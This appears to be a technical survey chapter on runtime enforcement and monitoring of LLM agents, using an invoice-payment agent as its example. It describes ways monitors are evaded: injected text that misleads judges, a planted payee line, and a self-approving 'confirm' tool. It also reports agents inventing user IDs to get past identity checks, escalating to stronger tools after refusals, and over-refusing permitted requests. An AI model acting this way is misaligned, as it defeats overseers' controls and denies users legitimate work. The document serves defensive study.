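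They also had OpenAI's o1, a language model, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs it had not been shown as examples, and prevented violations in 5 of the 8 driving scenarios. For the robot, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Newer models may write better rules, but a company would still want a person to review them.

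The rules added only milliseconds of delay. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, compared the reported overhead of six enforcement systems and found that only AgentSpec's developers had given a figure. None of the 38 studies measured the effect on total task time. For the invoice agent, reading four other systems would probably take longer than evaluating the rules, and waiting for a clerk would take longer still.

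### What later systems added

Agent-C, a later system in the review, intervenes while the model is still writing its call. It blocks any next word that would lead to a forbidden action, so the model has to continue with a permitted word. Agents using it reached full compliance in closed domains and completed more tasks than before, because they received a usable alternative where other systems return a refusal. This method requires close control over the model's output, which a company may not have when it rents the model from a provider.

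VeriGuard addresses errors in the policy by checking it mathematically before deployment, then using the verified version as a filter at runtime. This works only if someone can write out the full policy beforehand. ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate whether an agent is heading towards unsafe behaviour. In a household test, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks. Its method depends on sequences of actions, which the next section covers.

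LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, is designed to protect against hostile text. It combines a detector for manipulative instructions, a model that checks the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed, and a scanner for insecure code.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Instead of writing rules, a company can use a second language model to judge whether each proposed action is acceptable. This model can detect problems that don't appear as a value in any field, such as an order for "strategic advice" from a paper merchant or an email promising a customer a refund the company never agreed to. A fixed rule that compares €5,001 with €5,000 gives the same result every time, but it can't judge whether a description is odd for the supplier.

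Both make errors, but of different kinds. A rule fails in cases its writer didn't foresee, and it fails the same way each time, so a tester who finds the gap can close it. A rule can also be well formed but wrong. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language. In one test, 96% of the results had correct syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. The lower figure comes from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

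A judge's errors are harder to predict. A review by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of robot plans in which model judges found at most 90% of the problems, though at best every problem they reported was real. The review rates the study as having a high risk of bias. It also warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan may defend it when asked to check it, which is a reason to use a judge from a different model family.

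Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is bad, and a judge flags 90% of bad invoices and 2% of good ones. Over 1,000 invoices, it raises on average about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. The clerk would have to examine about 23 flagged invoices to find one bad one, and might well stop looking closely before then.

Judges also cost more than simple rules. A rule that compares two numbers costs practically nothing to run. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, when the design included a judge, though part of the increase came from a planning step added at the same time.

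Rules and judges differ most in their exposure to hostile text. A rule that compares the supplier's status with the word "approved" is unaffected by anything printed on the invoice. The same hidden sentence that misleads the agent can also mislead a judge that reads the invoice. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which outside text tries to hijack an agent, LlamaFirewall cut successful attacks by 90%, to 1.75% of attempts. But a fraudster can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.75% chance, 40 differently worded invoices would give about an even chance that at least one succeeds. Dantas and colleagues compare the safety coverage of seven enforcement systems, of which only LlamaFirewall had been explicitly tested against attackers.

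Rules lose much of this advantage when they interpret text themselves. One AgentSpec rule searches a program's source code for requests to websites outside an approved list. The rule might miss a request if the program assembles the address from fragments. A network restriction would be more dependable in this case because it acts on the connection itself.

Fixed rules should therefore decide whether the invoice agent's payments may go ahead. If a judge objects to an invoice, or the model itself flags an odd description, the only effect should be to send the invoice to the clerk. Where the output is mostly language, as with the agent that drafts explanations of money-laundering alerts, the company will have to rely more on a judge and on people.

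### The verifier tax

In a study by Sah and colleagues, a system intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential result in their review and call the gap the "verifier tax". Sah and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for the longer conversations and extra computation that checking causes.

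Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which an agent changes airline bookings or shop orders under a written policy and another model plays the customer. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, using three designs. In the first, the software executed every call immediately. The second added a planning step and a verifier given only general principles. The third also gave the verifier the policy. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

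A script then searched the traces for violations. The agent broke the rules if it changed anything before verifying the customer's identity, carried out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, or used an identifier that it had not obtained from the records. The study separates two kinds of success:

safe success rate = tasks completed with no violation ÷ all tasks

unsafe success rate = overall success rate − safe success rate

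If an agent completed 30 of 100 tasks but broke a rule in 26 of those 30, an ordinary benchmark would report only a 30% success rate, even though the agent completed just 4% of the tasks safely.

Most unsafe successes came from models that made up user IDs to get past the identity check. Agents seldom completed a task after one of their actions was blocked. The best recovery rate was 21%, for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks, and the rate was close to zero on complex retail tasks.

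Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to a business. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the same model acted as agent and verifier. When the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the software executed the latest one anyway so that the run could continue. No payment system should do this. The study counted any resulting violation as unsafe, but if the software had blocked the action, the run would probably have ended with an unfinished task. The 94% figure is also ambiguous because the paper's abstract presents it as a share of actions and its introduction presents it as a share of runs.

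The review also describes the mechanism differently from the original paper. Sah and colleagues attribute most of the unsafe successes to the invented identifiers, so many of those identifiers must have got past the verifier. But Dantas and colleagues write in the review that the verifier blocked them too and left the agents stuck in a loop.

A safe success rate below 5% also doesn't show how much the verifier reduced success, because weak models that often break rules would score badly without one. AgentSpec gives a cleaner measure for its robot because it compares the same safe tasks with and without rules. Completion fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so enforcement prevented about one in every 13 safe tasks that the robot would otherwise have finished.

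Dantas and colleagues give the τ-bench figures their lowest grade of certainty because nobody has replicated them. They also cite another benchmark, in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety constraint, but no system was blocking its actions. The general pattern that stopping bad actions does not by itself produce good results is more credible than any of the percentages.

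### Counting false blocks

For a company, the corresponding loss comes from false blocks, where the check stops an action that the domain allows. Sending a €7,400 invoice to the clerk is not a false block, because the domain excludes that invoice.

A company can test a new rule without disrupting work by running it in shadow mode, a step that *Context Is Not Authority* places before deployment. The rule checks real proposals and records what it would have done, but the clerk or the existing rules still determine the outcome. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that compares the invoice amount including VAT with an order amount that excludes it. At a VAT rate of 20%, a matching invoice would appear 20% too high, and the rule, once live, would block almost every payment. At 200 invoices a day, a shadow run would make this error obvious within the first hour. A rule that wrongly refuses one invoice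 in 500 would produce only about four errors in two weeks, so somebody has to check each refusal individually.

### Refusals that name the missing condition

The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. If the enforcement point returns only "denied", the response doesn't show whether the amount is too high, the supplier has lost its approval or a record is out of date. The agent may then repeat the call, try a different tool or look for a way around the check. The agents in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* often moved to more powerful tools after a failure.

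Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because a model learns mostly from examples in which actions succeed, so a history containing a refusal is unfamiliar and leads to more mistakes. Each mistake would then make the situation less familiar still. If the chance of an error is ε at each of T steps, the expected number of errors grows at most in proportion to Tε when errors stay separate, but can grow in proportion to T²ε when they compound. Doubling the task's length would then double the errors in the first case and could quadruple them in the second. None of the 38 studies tests this explanation.

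A more useful refusal includes the condition that failed and the next permitted step, such as "The purchase order data is four minutes old and the limit is one minute. Fetch the order again." The agent can do that with a tool it already has. If the check failed because the bank details changed 12 days ago, the agent can't fix the problem, so the message should tell it to send the invoice to the clerk and stop. AgentSpec supports the first case by returning the violation to the model, which then plans a corrective action.

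Explaining why an action was rejected does not guarantee that the agent will recover. The verifier in the τ-bench study returned a critique with each rejection, and the small models still rarely recovered. An explanation can even lead to the wrong fix, as when an agent learns it needs a customer number and invents one. Sah and colleagues propose "strict grounding gates" against invented identifiers, and Dantas and colleagues similarly recommend checking identifiers against the actual records.

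The invoice agent already has this protection for order numbers. If an invoice doesn't list a purchase order, the model might search for an open order from the same supplier with a similar amount. But the enforcement point takes the order number from the invoice register, so the order the model found has no effect. The company should also limit the number of attempts. For example, after two refusals for the same invoice, the harness can pass it to the clerk with the reasons for both.

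## Monitoring sequences of actions

A furniture supplier sends an invoice for €12,000, and the agent pays it in three payments of €4,000. The payment service checks each payment separately against its €5,000 limit and releases all three, even though the invoice should have gone to the clerk.

The enforcement point would stop this if it ran the full domain check, because it reads the invoice's whole amount from the register. It would still miss the same purchase if it were split one step earlier, into three orders of €4,000 with an invoice for each, because every invoice would satisfy the domain table. A check can detect this pattern only if it uses a record of earlier payments.

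Runtime verification is a method from computer science for monitoring sequences of actions. An engineer uses a precise notation to write a rule about the order of events, and a runtime monitor reads the trace one event at a time and reports whether the rule holds.

### Rules about order

The notation is called temporal logic. Its main operators each make a claim about a statement p, as seen from one event in the trace:

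- G p, "always p": p holds at this event and at every later one.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds at this event or at some later one.
- O p, "once p": p holds at this event or held at some earlier one.

Consider the fraud in which the purchasing department's agent replaced a supplier's account number, and the invoice agent began paying the fraudster 30 days later. The company wants a rule that after a change of bank details, the agent pays the supplier nothing until an employee has approved the new details. A first attempt might be

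G (pay(s) → O approve(s))

where s is a supplier and the arrow means "if … then". This rule is wrong, because an approval from March would still satisfy it after a change in June. The approval has to come after the change, which takes one more operator. "p W q", or "p weak until q", means that p holds until q occurs, or indefinitely if q never occurs. With ¬ for "not", the rule becomes

G (change(s) → (¬pay(s) W approve(s)))

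A second rule limits the payments on one invoice, i:

G (paid(i) ≤ €5,000)

Here paid(i) is the sum of all payments on that invoice up to and including the current event. Both rules apply to every supplier and every invoice.

### A monitor steps through six events

The furniture supplier has two open invoices, A for €12,000 and B for €1,840. The table shows the monitor's state after each event. It leaves out the domain check to focus on the two rules.

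| Event | Date | What happens | New details awaiting approval? | Paid on A | Paid on B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June | Agent proposes €4,000 on A | No | €4,000 | €0 | Allow |
| 2 | 3 June | Supplier's bank details change | Yes | €4,000 | €0 | No violation |
| 3 | 6 July | Agent proposes €1,840 on B | Yes | €4,000 | €0 | Refuse: no approval since the change |
| 4 | 7 July | Employee approves the new details | No | €4,000 | €0 | No violation |
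| 5 | 7 July | Agent proposes €1,840 on B again | No | €4,000 | €1,840 | Allow |
| 6 | 8 July | Agent proposes €4,000 on A | No | €4,000 | €1,840 | Refuse: the total on A would be €8,000 |

At event 3, the bank details are 33 days old, so the domain's 30-day condition would have let the payment through.

The monitor only needs to store a yes or no for each supplier and a total for each invoice. It checks each proposed payment as if it had gone through, and restores the earlier state if it refuses the payment. ContrAgent, a monitor described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), treats refused calls the same way. If two copies of the agent share a monitor, the monitor must check and update the total in one indivisible step, as with the daily cap.

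Events 2 and 4 did not come from the invoice agent. Its trace contains only its tool calls, so the company also has to send the monitor every change and approval from the supplier database. The events span five weeks and many sessions. If restarting the monitor reset the second event's "yes" to "no", the payment at event 3 would go through.

### What an unfinished trace can prove

If the payment at event 6 had gone through, the company would have paid €8,000 on invoice A. No later payment could reduce that total, so the rule would be violated however the trace continued. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) calls the trace up to such a point a bad prefix. A finite trace u is a bad prefix for a rule if the combined trace uv violates the rule for every possible continuation v. A monitor can prove a violation before the trace ends only once it has seen a bad prefix.

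Some useful rules have none. Suppose the agent can put an invoice on hold, and the company wants every hold to be released eventually:

G (hold(i) → F release(i))

While a hold is open, the trace doesn't satisfy the rule, but a later release would fix that. After the release, the trace satisfies the rule, but the agent may place another hold. Xiao and colleagues therefore distinguish four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far and violated so far. While the agent keeps working, the verdict on the rule about holds only moves between the last two. A monitor that raises an alert only for permanent violations would not raise one even if a hold had lasted a year.

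The end of the trace settles the matter, and ContrAgent counts a duty that is still open when the session ends as a failure. This suits a short task. An invoice agent's session may last two minutes, though, and a legitimate hold may last two days. The company needs a deadline instead:

G (hold(i) → F≤48h release(i))

If the agent places a hold at 10:00 on Monday and nobody releases it, the monitor can prove a violation just after 10:00 on Wednesday. It needs timestamps for this, and its own clock because there may be no event at that moment to trigger a check. Elkoussy and Perez's rule language, AgentLTL, can also set a deadline as a number of tool calls, but such a deadline never expires while the agent is idle.

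Blocking an agent's calls does not get an overdue hold released. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of its open duties at the end of a session. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and blocks the agent's closing call while a duty is open, though in the paper's main tests this blocking stops after 25 tool calls. For the invoice agent, a hold that passes its deadline should go to the clerk.

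### Particular suppliers and sums

Basic temporal logic has only statements that are true or false at each event, such as "a payment occurred". A monitor limited to these statements couldn't match an approval to a particular supplier, so approving a stationery firm's new account would also release payments to the furniture supplier. Anand and colleagues describe a travel agent that must not book flights for trips under 500 km. If the monitor ignored which trip each distance belonged to, one short trip would rule out flights on every route.

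First-order temporal logic adds variables, such as s and i, and the phrase "for every". In AgentLTL, the monitor collects the values that occur in the trace and checks the rule separately for each one, so its memory use grows with the number of suppliers and invoices. The company can delete an invoice's total only when the payment service will no longer accept payments on that invoice.

The €5,000 rule also needs arithmetic, since basic logic would require a separate statement for every possible total. ContrAgent keeps totals and counts in counters outside the logical rule. Before each call, it updates the counter, compares it with the limit, and passes only the result, true or false, to the rule.

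*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called metric first-order temporal logic, which has both variables and time windows. One of the paper's rules reports the third time an agent activates the same device within six hours. The company could catch the split order with a similar rule that flags a third payment to one supplier within seven days if the three payments total more than €5,000. Some suppliers bill that often for good reasons, so flagged invoices should go to the clerk.

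### How well the monitors worked

The four studies used their monitors differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. A dash means that the study's main results do not include that figure.

| Study | Role of the monitor | Violations | False alarms | Tasks completed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026 | Blocked calls live | Compliance rose for 5 of 7 models | – | Correct answers rose by 1.9 percentage points on average | – |
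| Xiao and colleagues, September 2026, customer service | Blocked calls live | Correct handling of forbidden requests rose from 32% to 98% | – | 90%, against 91% without the monitor | 0.135 s per task |
| Xiao and colleagues, September 2026, AgentDojo | Judged recordings | Successful attacks would fall from 18.0% to 5.3% | 0.8% | – | 0.16 ms per call |
| Kekatos and colleagues, October 2026 | Judged recordings | Flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of STAC attacks | 29.3% of harmless runs | – | – |
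| Anand and colleagues, October 2026 | Blocked calls and gave advice live | – | – | GPT-5.4 mini completed 40–77% of tasks correctly five times out of five, against 21–62% without the monitor | 0.14 s per call for one small model |

### Judging recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitoring program, and ran no agents themselves. The STAC benchmark consists of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. The AgentDojo recordings were of GPT-4o and included 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs.

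Five general rules each required an approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. Two independently developed or verified monitoring programs flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly, so MonPoly was probably applying the rules correctly.

Most of the false alarms arose because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The user speaks only once, at the start, and never gets a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore fired on every risky type of action, whether or not it was legitimate. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. A company that switched on such rules without connecting its approval system to the monitor would have the same problem.

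A more specific rule allowed a transfer only to a payee that had already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with the general rule on payments, it cut false alarms in banking from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The harmless sample had only 25 runs, though false alarms also fell across recordings of other models.

ContrAgent had a far lower false-alarm rate of 0.8% on AgentDojo, but Xiao and colleagues gave it a list of legitimate targets for each task, partly taken from the benchmark's own reference solutions. An accounts department has something similar in its orders and approved suppliers. An agent that answers arbitrary emails has no such list, so its false-alarm rate would probably be closer to the one Kekatos and colleagues found.

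The two teams' results differ even more on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records, while ContrAgent caught 87.0% with rules written from the benchmark's own list of risks. The choice of rules seems to matter much more than the choice of logic. Both teams report that many of the misses involve harmful text, which a monitor of tool calls can't evaluate.

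A replay also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. For that, the monitor has to intervene.

### Blocking calls as they happen

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, where an agent handles customer requests in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, under a written procedure that forbids some requests. Without any safeguard, the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 91% of permitted tasks but correctly handled only 32% of forbidden ones.

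| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled correctly | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The agent with written instructions often refused permitted requests, and it refused more of them as the procedures got longer. With ten or more conditions, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, correct handling of forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45% with written instructions but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

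The 98% figure may be too high. The researchers also applied the same rules to recorded runs of 23 models on the same benchmark, and the rules caught about 75% of unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the rules caught only 54.7%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the rules did not cover. They may also have used easier cases in the live test or counted safety differently. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent is based on its software.

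ContrAgent's high completion rate contrasts with the verifier tax seen in small models when a judge rejected their calls, probably because ContrAgent's refusals include the next step, such as checking the refund policy first. MENTOR gives more guidance. It uses the rules to work out in advance which tools are forbidden at each point and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. When it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, with corrected arguments if necessary.

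Anand and colleagues compared it with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread a rule about asking the user for confirmation. The agent ran out of attempts without booking anything.

The researchers who tested MENTOR mainly measured the share of tasks that an agent completed within the rules in all five attempts. This measure suits a company that repeats the same work every day. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of single attempts at airline tasks both with and without MENTOR, but the share of tasks it got right all five times rose from 55% to 64% with MENTOR. The main benchmark came partly from the same researchers, but others created SOPBench, where the small model Qwen3 improved from 37% to 80% on banking tasks.

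Anand and colleagues describe the delay MENTOR adds as negligible. On one set of tasks, the time per call rose from 0.59 to 0.73 seconds for Llama 3.1 and from 19 to 29 seconds for the larger Qwen3.6, though Qwen3.6's time fell on other tasks. These times include the time the model takes to generate text, so the monitor probably accounts for only part of the difference.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures with arithmetic tools, some of which needed as many as 50 tool calls. The models mostly chose the right tools but used them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order.

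The monitor had two versions. The milder one blocked a wrong call and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. This raised the compliance score, a weighted share of satisfied rules, from 0.596 to 0.867 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though scores fell slightly for two models that were already compliant. The stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. According to the paper's table, this gave three of the seven models their lowest compliance scores (the text says four), since a stopped agent can't correct its mistakes.

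A payment monitor can instead keep blocking the forbidden payment while letting the agent fetch a missing record or pass the invoice to the clerk. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can leave records inconsistent, a problem they could not demonstrate with their artificial tools.

### Turning a procedure into rules

Each of these monitors depends on somebody translating a written procedure into rules. If the translation is wrong, the monitor still gives definite verdicts, so the error is easy to miss.

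Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules by hand. Elkoussy and Perez generated theirs from the correct solution to each artificial task, which a company would not have. In the other two studies, language models did most of the rule-writing.

In ContrAgent, a model drafts each rule from a fixed set of about 20 tests, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool. An ordinary program then connects the draft to the actual tools, and the system translates the result back into plain language for a person to review.

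MENTOR uses three models. One translates the procedure into draft rules, and a second writes example traces and labels each as compliant or not. A program runs the rules on these examples and returns any mismatches to the two models, and the third model settles disputes. The process stops when the rules and labels match or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not prove the rules correct, since both models may misread the same sentence in the procedure.

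None of the four studies gives a direct error rate for translated rules. Anand and colleagues measured the effect indirectly, by changing the model that translated the rules. On one set of office tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. On a set of retail tasks, the choice of translating model made little difference. A finance department therefore can't assume that a model that translates one procedure well will do well on the next.

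### Turning results into events

Rules refer to events such as payments, changes and approvals, so somebody also has to decide which tool calls count as each. Kekatos and colleagues did this by searching the tools' names for certain words. The results exactly matched their hand-assigned labels for 47 of 54 tools. An early version searched for the fragment "ack", which also occurs in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. It also classified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. With the same rules, the false-alarm rate ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% across four ways of classifying the tools.

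Tool names can also be misleading even when the search works as intended. In one STAC attack, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes the data. The monitor counts the first call as an approval and raises no alert, although the agent itself made the call. For the invoice agent, an approval event should come only from the system where employees approve changes, and should include the employee's name and the exact account number.

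Free text is harder to convert. If a supplier replies "Yes, that's our new account, but please wait until Monday", a program has to decide whether this is a confirmation. MENTOR gives such text to another language model, which assigns it one of a few fixed labels. In one test domain, Qwen3 succeeded three times out of three on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, 68% with a small model that the researchers trained for the job, and only 2% to 7% with five open models that had no special training. Using MENTOR with a poor labeller was worse than not using it at all, since Qwen3 alone succeeded five times out of five on 33% of those tasks.

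An attacker can also write text that the monitor mistakes for an event. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the recordings, formatted like an entry in the account data, that named the attacker's account as a known payee. The payee rule then missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. This fix would not help if the attacker controlled the database itself.

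### Checking the translation

The company can check a rule with short traces whose correct verdict the clerks already know. The most useful ones differ from a correct sequence in a single detail. For the rule on bank details, they could include these:

| Trace | Correct verdict on the payment | Mistake that the trace would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Change, approval, payment | Allow | The rule is too strict |
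| Approval, change, payment | Refuse | The rule accepts an approval from before the change |
| Change, approval, second change, payment | Refuse | One approval covers all later changes |
| Change at one supplier, approval at another, payment to the first | Refuse | The rule ignores which supplier each event concerns |
| Change, agent calls a "confirm" tool, payment | Refuse | The agent can approve the change itself |

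People who know the procedure should write these traces without seeing the translated rule, so that they don't repeat its mistakes.

Rules can also contradict each other. One may require the agent to write a closing note immediately after each payment, while another requires it to update the order immediately after each payment. ContrAgent checks whether all its rules can hold together, but these two would pass because an agent that never makes a payment satisfies both. The company should therefore also confirm that an ordinary payment can satisfy every rule at once.

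A rule that never fires may be receiving no events. If a software update renames the event "bank details changed", the monitor will stop detecting these changes and allow every payment. The company can catch this by comparing the monitor's records with the supplier database. If the database shows nine changes of bank details in a quarter and the monitor has recorded none, the connection between them is broken.

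## Detecting drift and departure from the domain

A monitor's rules cover only the changes that somebody thought of. The agent, its tools and the invoices it receives can also change gradually after approval, which engineers call drift. Drift can happen without any single event in the trace breaking a rule, so a company has to look for it by comparing the agent's recent work with its earlier work.

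### Three kinds of departure

People say that an agent "has left its domain" when they may mean any of three events. A condition of the ODD can fail, an input can be unlike past inputs, or the agent can start to behave differently. Each can happen without the other two:

| Invoice case | Conditions of the ODD | Input | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper merchant changed its bank details 12 days ago and sends its usual monthly invoice | One fails | Usual | Usual |
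| An approved supplier sends its first invoice in Finnish, in a new layout, and every record matches | All hold | Unusual | Usual |
| After a model update, the agent stops looking up the supplier's record before it proposes a payment | All hold | Usual | Changed |

Only the first case is a domain exit, so that invoice must go to the clerk. The agent should pay the Finnish invoice, because the company deliberately left language and layout unrestricted. In the third case the payments are still correct, because the enforcement point reads the supplier's record itself. But the company has lost one of its two checks, and its test results no longer match the behavior of the agent in service.

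Drift can also happen inside the domain. If suppliers gradually move from one-page bills to long ones with many lines, every invoice may still meet all six conditions while the agent makes more mistakes. The success rate depends on the mix of cases, as it did for the classifier that recognised cats better than dogs.

### Why an unusual input is not a domain exit

A detector of unusual inputs scores each new input by how much it differs from a collection of earlier ones. Bensalem and colleagues point out that such detectors identify inputs unlike the training data but do not determine whether current conditions are within the ODD.

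The two questions use different information. The score for the merchant's monthly invoice is based on the invoice itself, which looks like all the others. The failed condition is recorded in the supplier database's change log and can't be detected by analyzing the invoice.

Even when the information is on the invoice, the detector does not encode the domain's boundary. If most past invoices were between €200 and €3,000, one for €4,950 looks odd and one for €5,050 only slightly odder, though only the first is inside the domain. A detector can also learn from inputs that were outside the domain. If a faulty check let the agent pay invoices in Swiss francs for six months, and the company then used those months as its past inputs, the detector would treat francs as normal.

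These detectors are still useful because an ODD permits whatever it does not mention. An unusual input is often the first sign of a condition the writers overlooked. The company can process the Finnish invoice as normal and add it to a list that somebody reviews each week to decide whether the domain needs another row.

### What to record and compare

Hsu and colleagues warn that a bounded deployment can become unbounded "without any explicit institutional decision", for example when its tool catalogue grows or its credentials change. To notice this, a company needs a record of the deployment as approved. Their record includes the parts that define a deployment in a Profile, as well as the harness's settings, the servers that supply the tools, the date and, if several agents work together, which agents may delegate to which others.

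For the invoice agent, the company could keep these records:

| What to record | Compare it with | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | The approved versions | Somebody changed a part without a new test |
| Permissions of the agent's credentials | The approved permissions | The agent has gained access |
| Refusals, counted separately for each condition | Earlier weeks | Suppliers have changed, or a check has failed |
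| Invoices passed to the clerk | Earlier weeks | The agent has become more cautious or less |
| Retries | Earlier weeks | A tool is slow, broken or returning a new format |
| Order and frequency of tool calls | Traces from the approval test | The agent is working differently |
| Payments, credit notes and supplier complaints | Bank and supplier records | Payments are wrong |

The first two rows need only a daily comparison of settings, and any difference is unambiguous. The middle rows are harder to interpret. A fall in refusals may mean that suppliers now send better invoices, or that the program that refuses invoices has stopped working. Someone has to look at a few cases to tell which.

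A provider may alter a model without renaming it, and a tool may change behind the same interface, so matching version numbers do not rule out a change. A shift in the agent's pattern of tool calls can reveal one.

The agent must not be able to edit any of these records. If the monitor reads a log that the agent can write to, a manipulated agent can falsely report that all is well. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, includes compromised operational evidence among the threats to such agents.

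### A healthy trace and a wrong payment

Wang and colleagues stress that an agent can complete a task without succeeding at it, and that a run can fail with no visible abnormality while it is under way. An ordinary log monitor checks for errors, timeouts and odd patterns, so it would miss such a failure.

Suppose the paper merchant delivers part of an order and bills €1,480. The software that turns invoices into fixed fields swaps two digits and stores €1,840. The order is for €1,820, so the amount matches within 2%. The agent reads the invoice, the order and the supplier's record, proposes the payment and receives a confirmation number. All four calls succeed in the right sequence. The enforcement point reads the amount from the same register as the agent, so it detects no error and the company pays €360 too much.

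To find this error, the company has to compare the payment with a record that does not come from the register. Accountants call this reconciliation. The bank statement does not help here, because it shows €1,840 leaving the account, as the payment service requested. It would reveal a payment that the service confirmed and the bank later rejected. The warehouse's delivery record shows that only part of the order arrived, and the merchant's monthly statement shows €1,480 billed and €1,840 received.

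Reconciliation is often slow. If the software misreads one invoice in 100 in this way and the agent handles 200 a day, the agent makes two wrong payments each working day. A company that waits for statements at the end of the month will have made about 42 wrong payments over 21 working days. If the clerk instead compares 20 randomly chosen payments a day with the original invoices, they will find the first error after five or six working days on average, when the agent has made about 11. Checking 100 a day would usually find one within two days, but it would take five times the work.

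### Thresholds and longer comparisons

The simplest way to detect a change is to set a threshold on a count. Suppose 10% of the 200 daily invoices, or 20 a day, normally go to the clerk. If invoices are independent, chance alone makes that number vary with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off when 33 invoices go to the clerk in a day.

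This would quickly catch a broken purchase order system, which sends nearly every invoice to the clerk. It would miss a rise from 10% to 12%, because sending 24 invoices to the clerk in a day is normal. Over 20 working days, the company expects 400 of 4,000 invoices to go to the clerk, with a standard deviation of 19. A rise to 12% produces 480, which is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. A long window can detect small changes, but only late, so it makes sense to run both a short window and a long one.

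A count also reduces the agent's work to one number. The company can instead compare the whole mix of tool calls with the mix during approval, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P and Q for the two mixes and M for their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) adds up, over all tools, the share of each tool in P times log₂(its share in P ÷ its share in M). The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common.

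At approval, each of the invoice agent's four kinds of call made up 25% of the total. If the agent stops looking up suppliers, the other three rise to a third each and the divergence is about 0.14. If it skips the lookup for only half the invoices, the divergence is 0.013, which a company would easily miss without a large sample. If it looks up the supplier after the payment instead of before, the shares do not change and the divergence is 0, but a rule about the order of events catches the change at once.

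### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines such a comparison with explicit rules. A contract lists the conditions that must hold before the agent starts, the rules the agent must follow, and a way to recover when it breaks certain ones. The agent must follow hard rules at every step but may break soft rules if it recovers in time.

The guarantee has three parameters, written (p, δ, k), and applies to a session of T steps. Let H(t) be the share of hard rules that hold at step t, and S(t) the share of soft rules. An agent meets the guarantee if both of these statements are true:

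- With probability at least p, H(t) = 1 at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever S(t) falls below 1 − δ, it is back at 1 − δ or above within k steps.

δ is the share of soft rules the agent may break without having to recover. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as a confidence level, which is a different quantity. If the invoice agent has ten soft rules about its closing notes, with δ = 0.1 and k = 2, a note may break one rule, but if it breaks two, the agent must correct it within two steps. The rules about payments have to be hard because no later step can get the money back.

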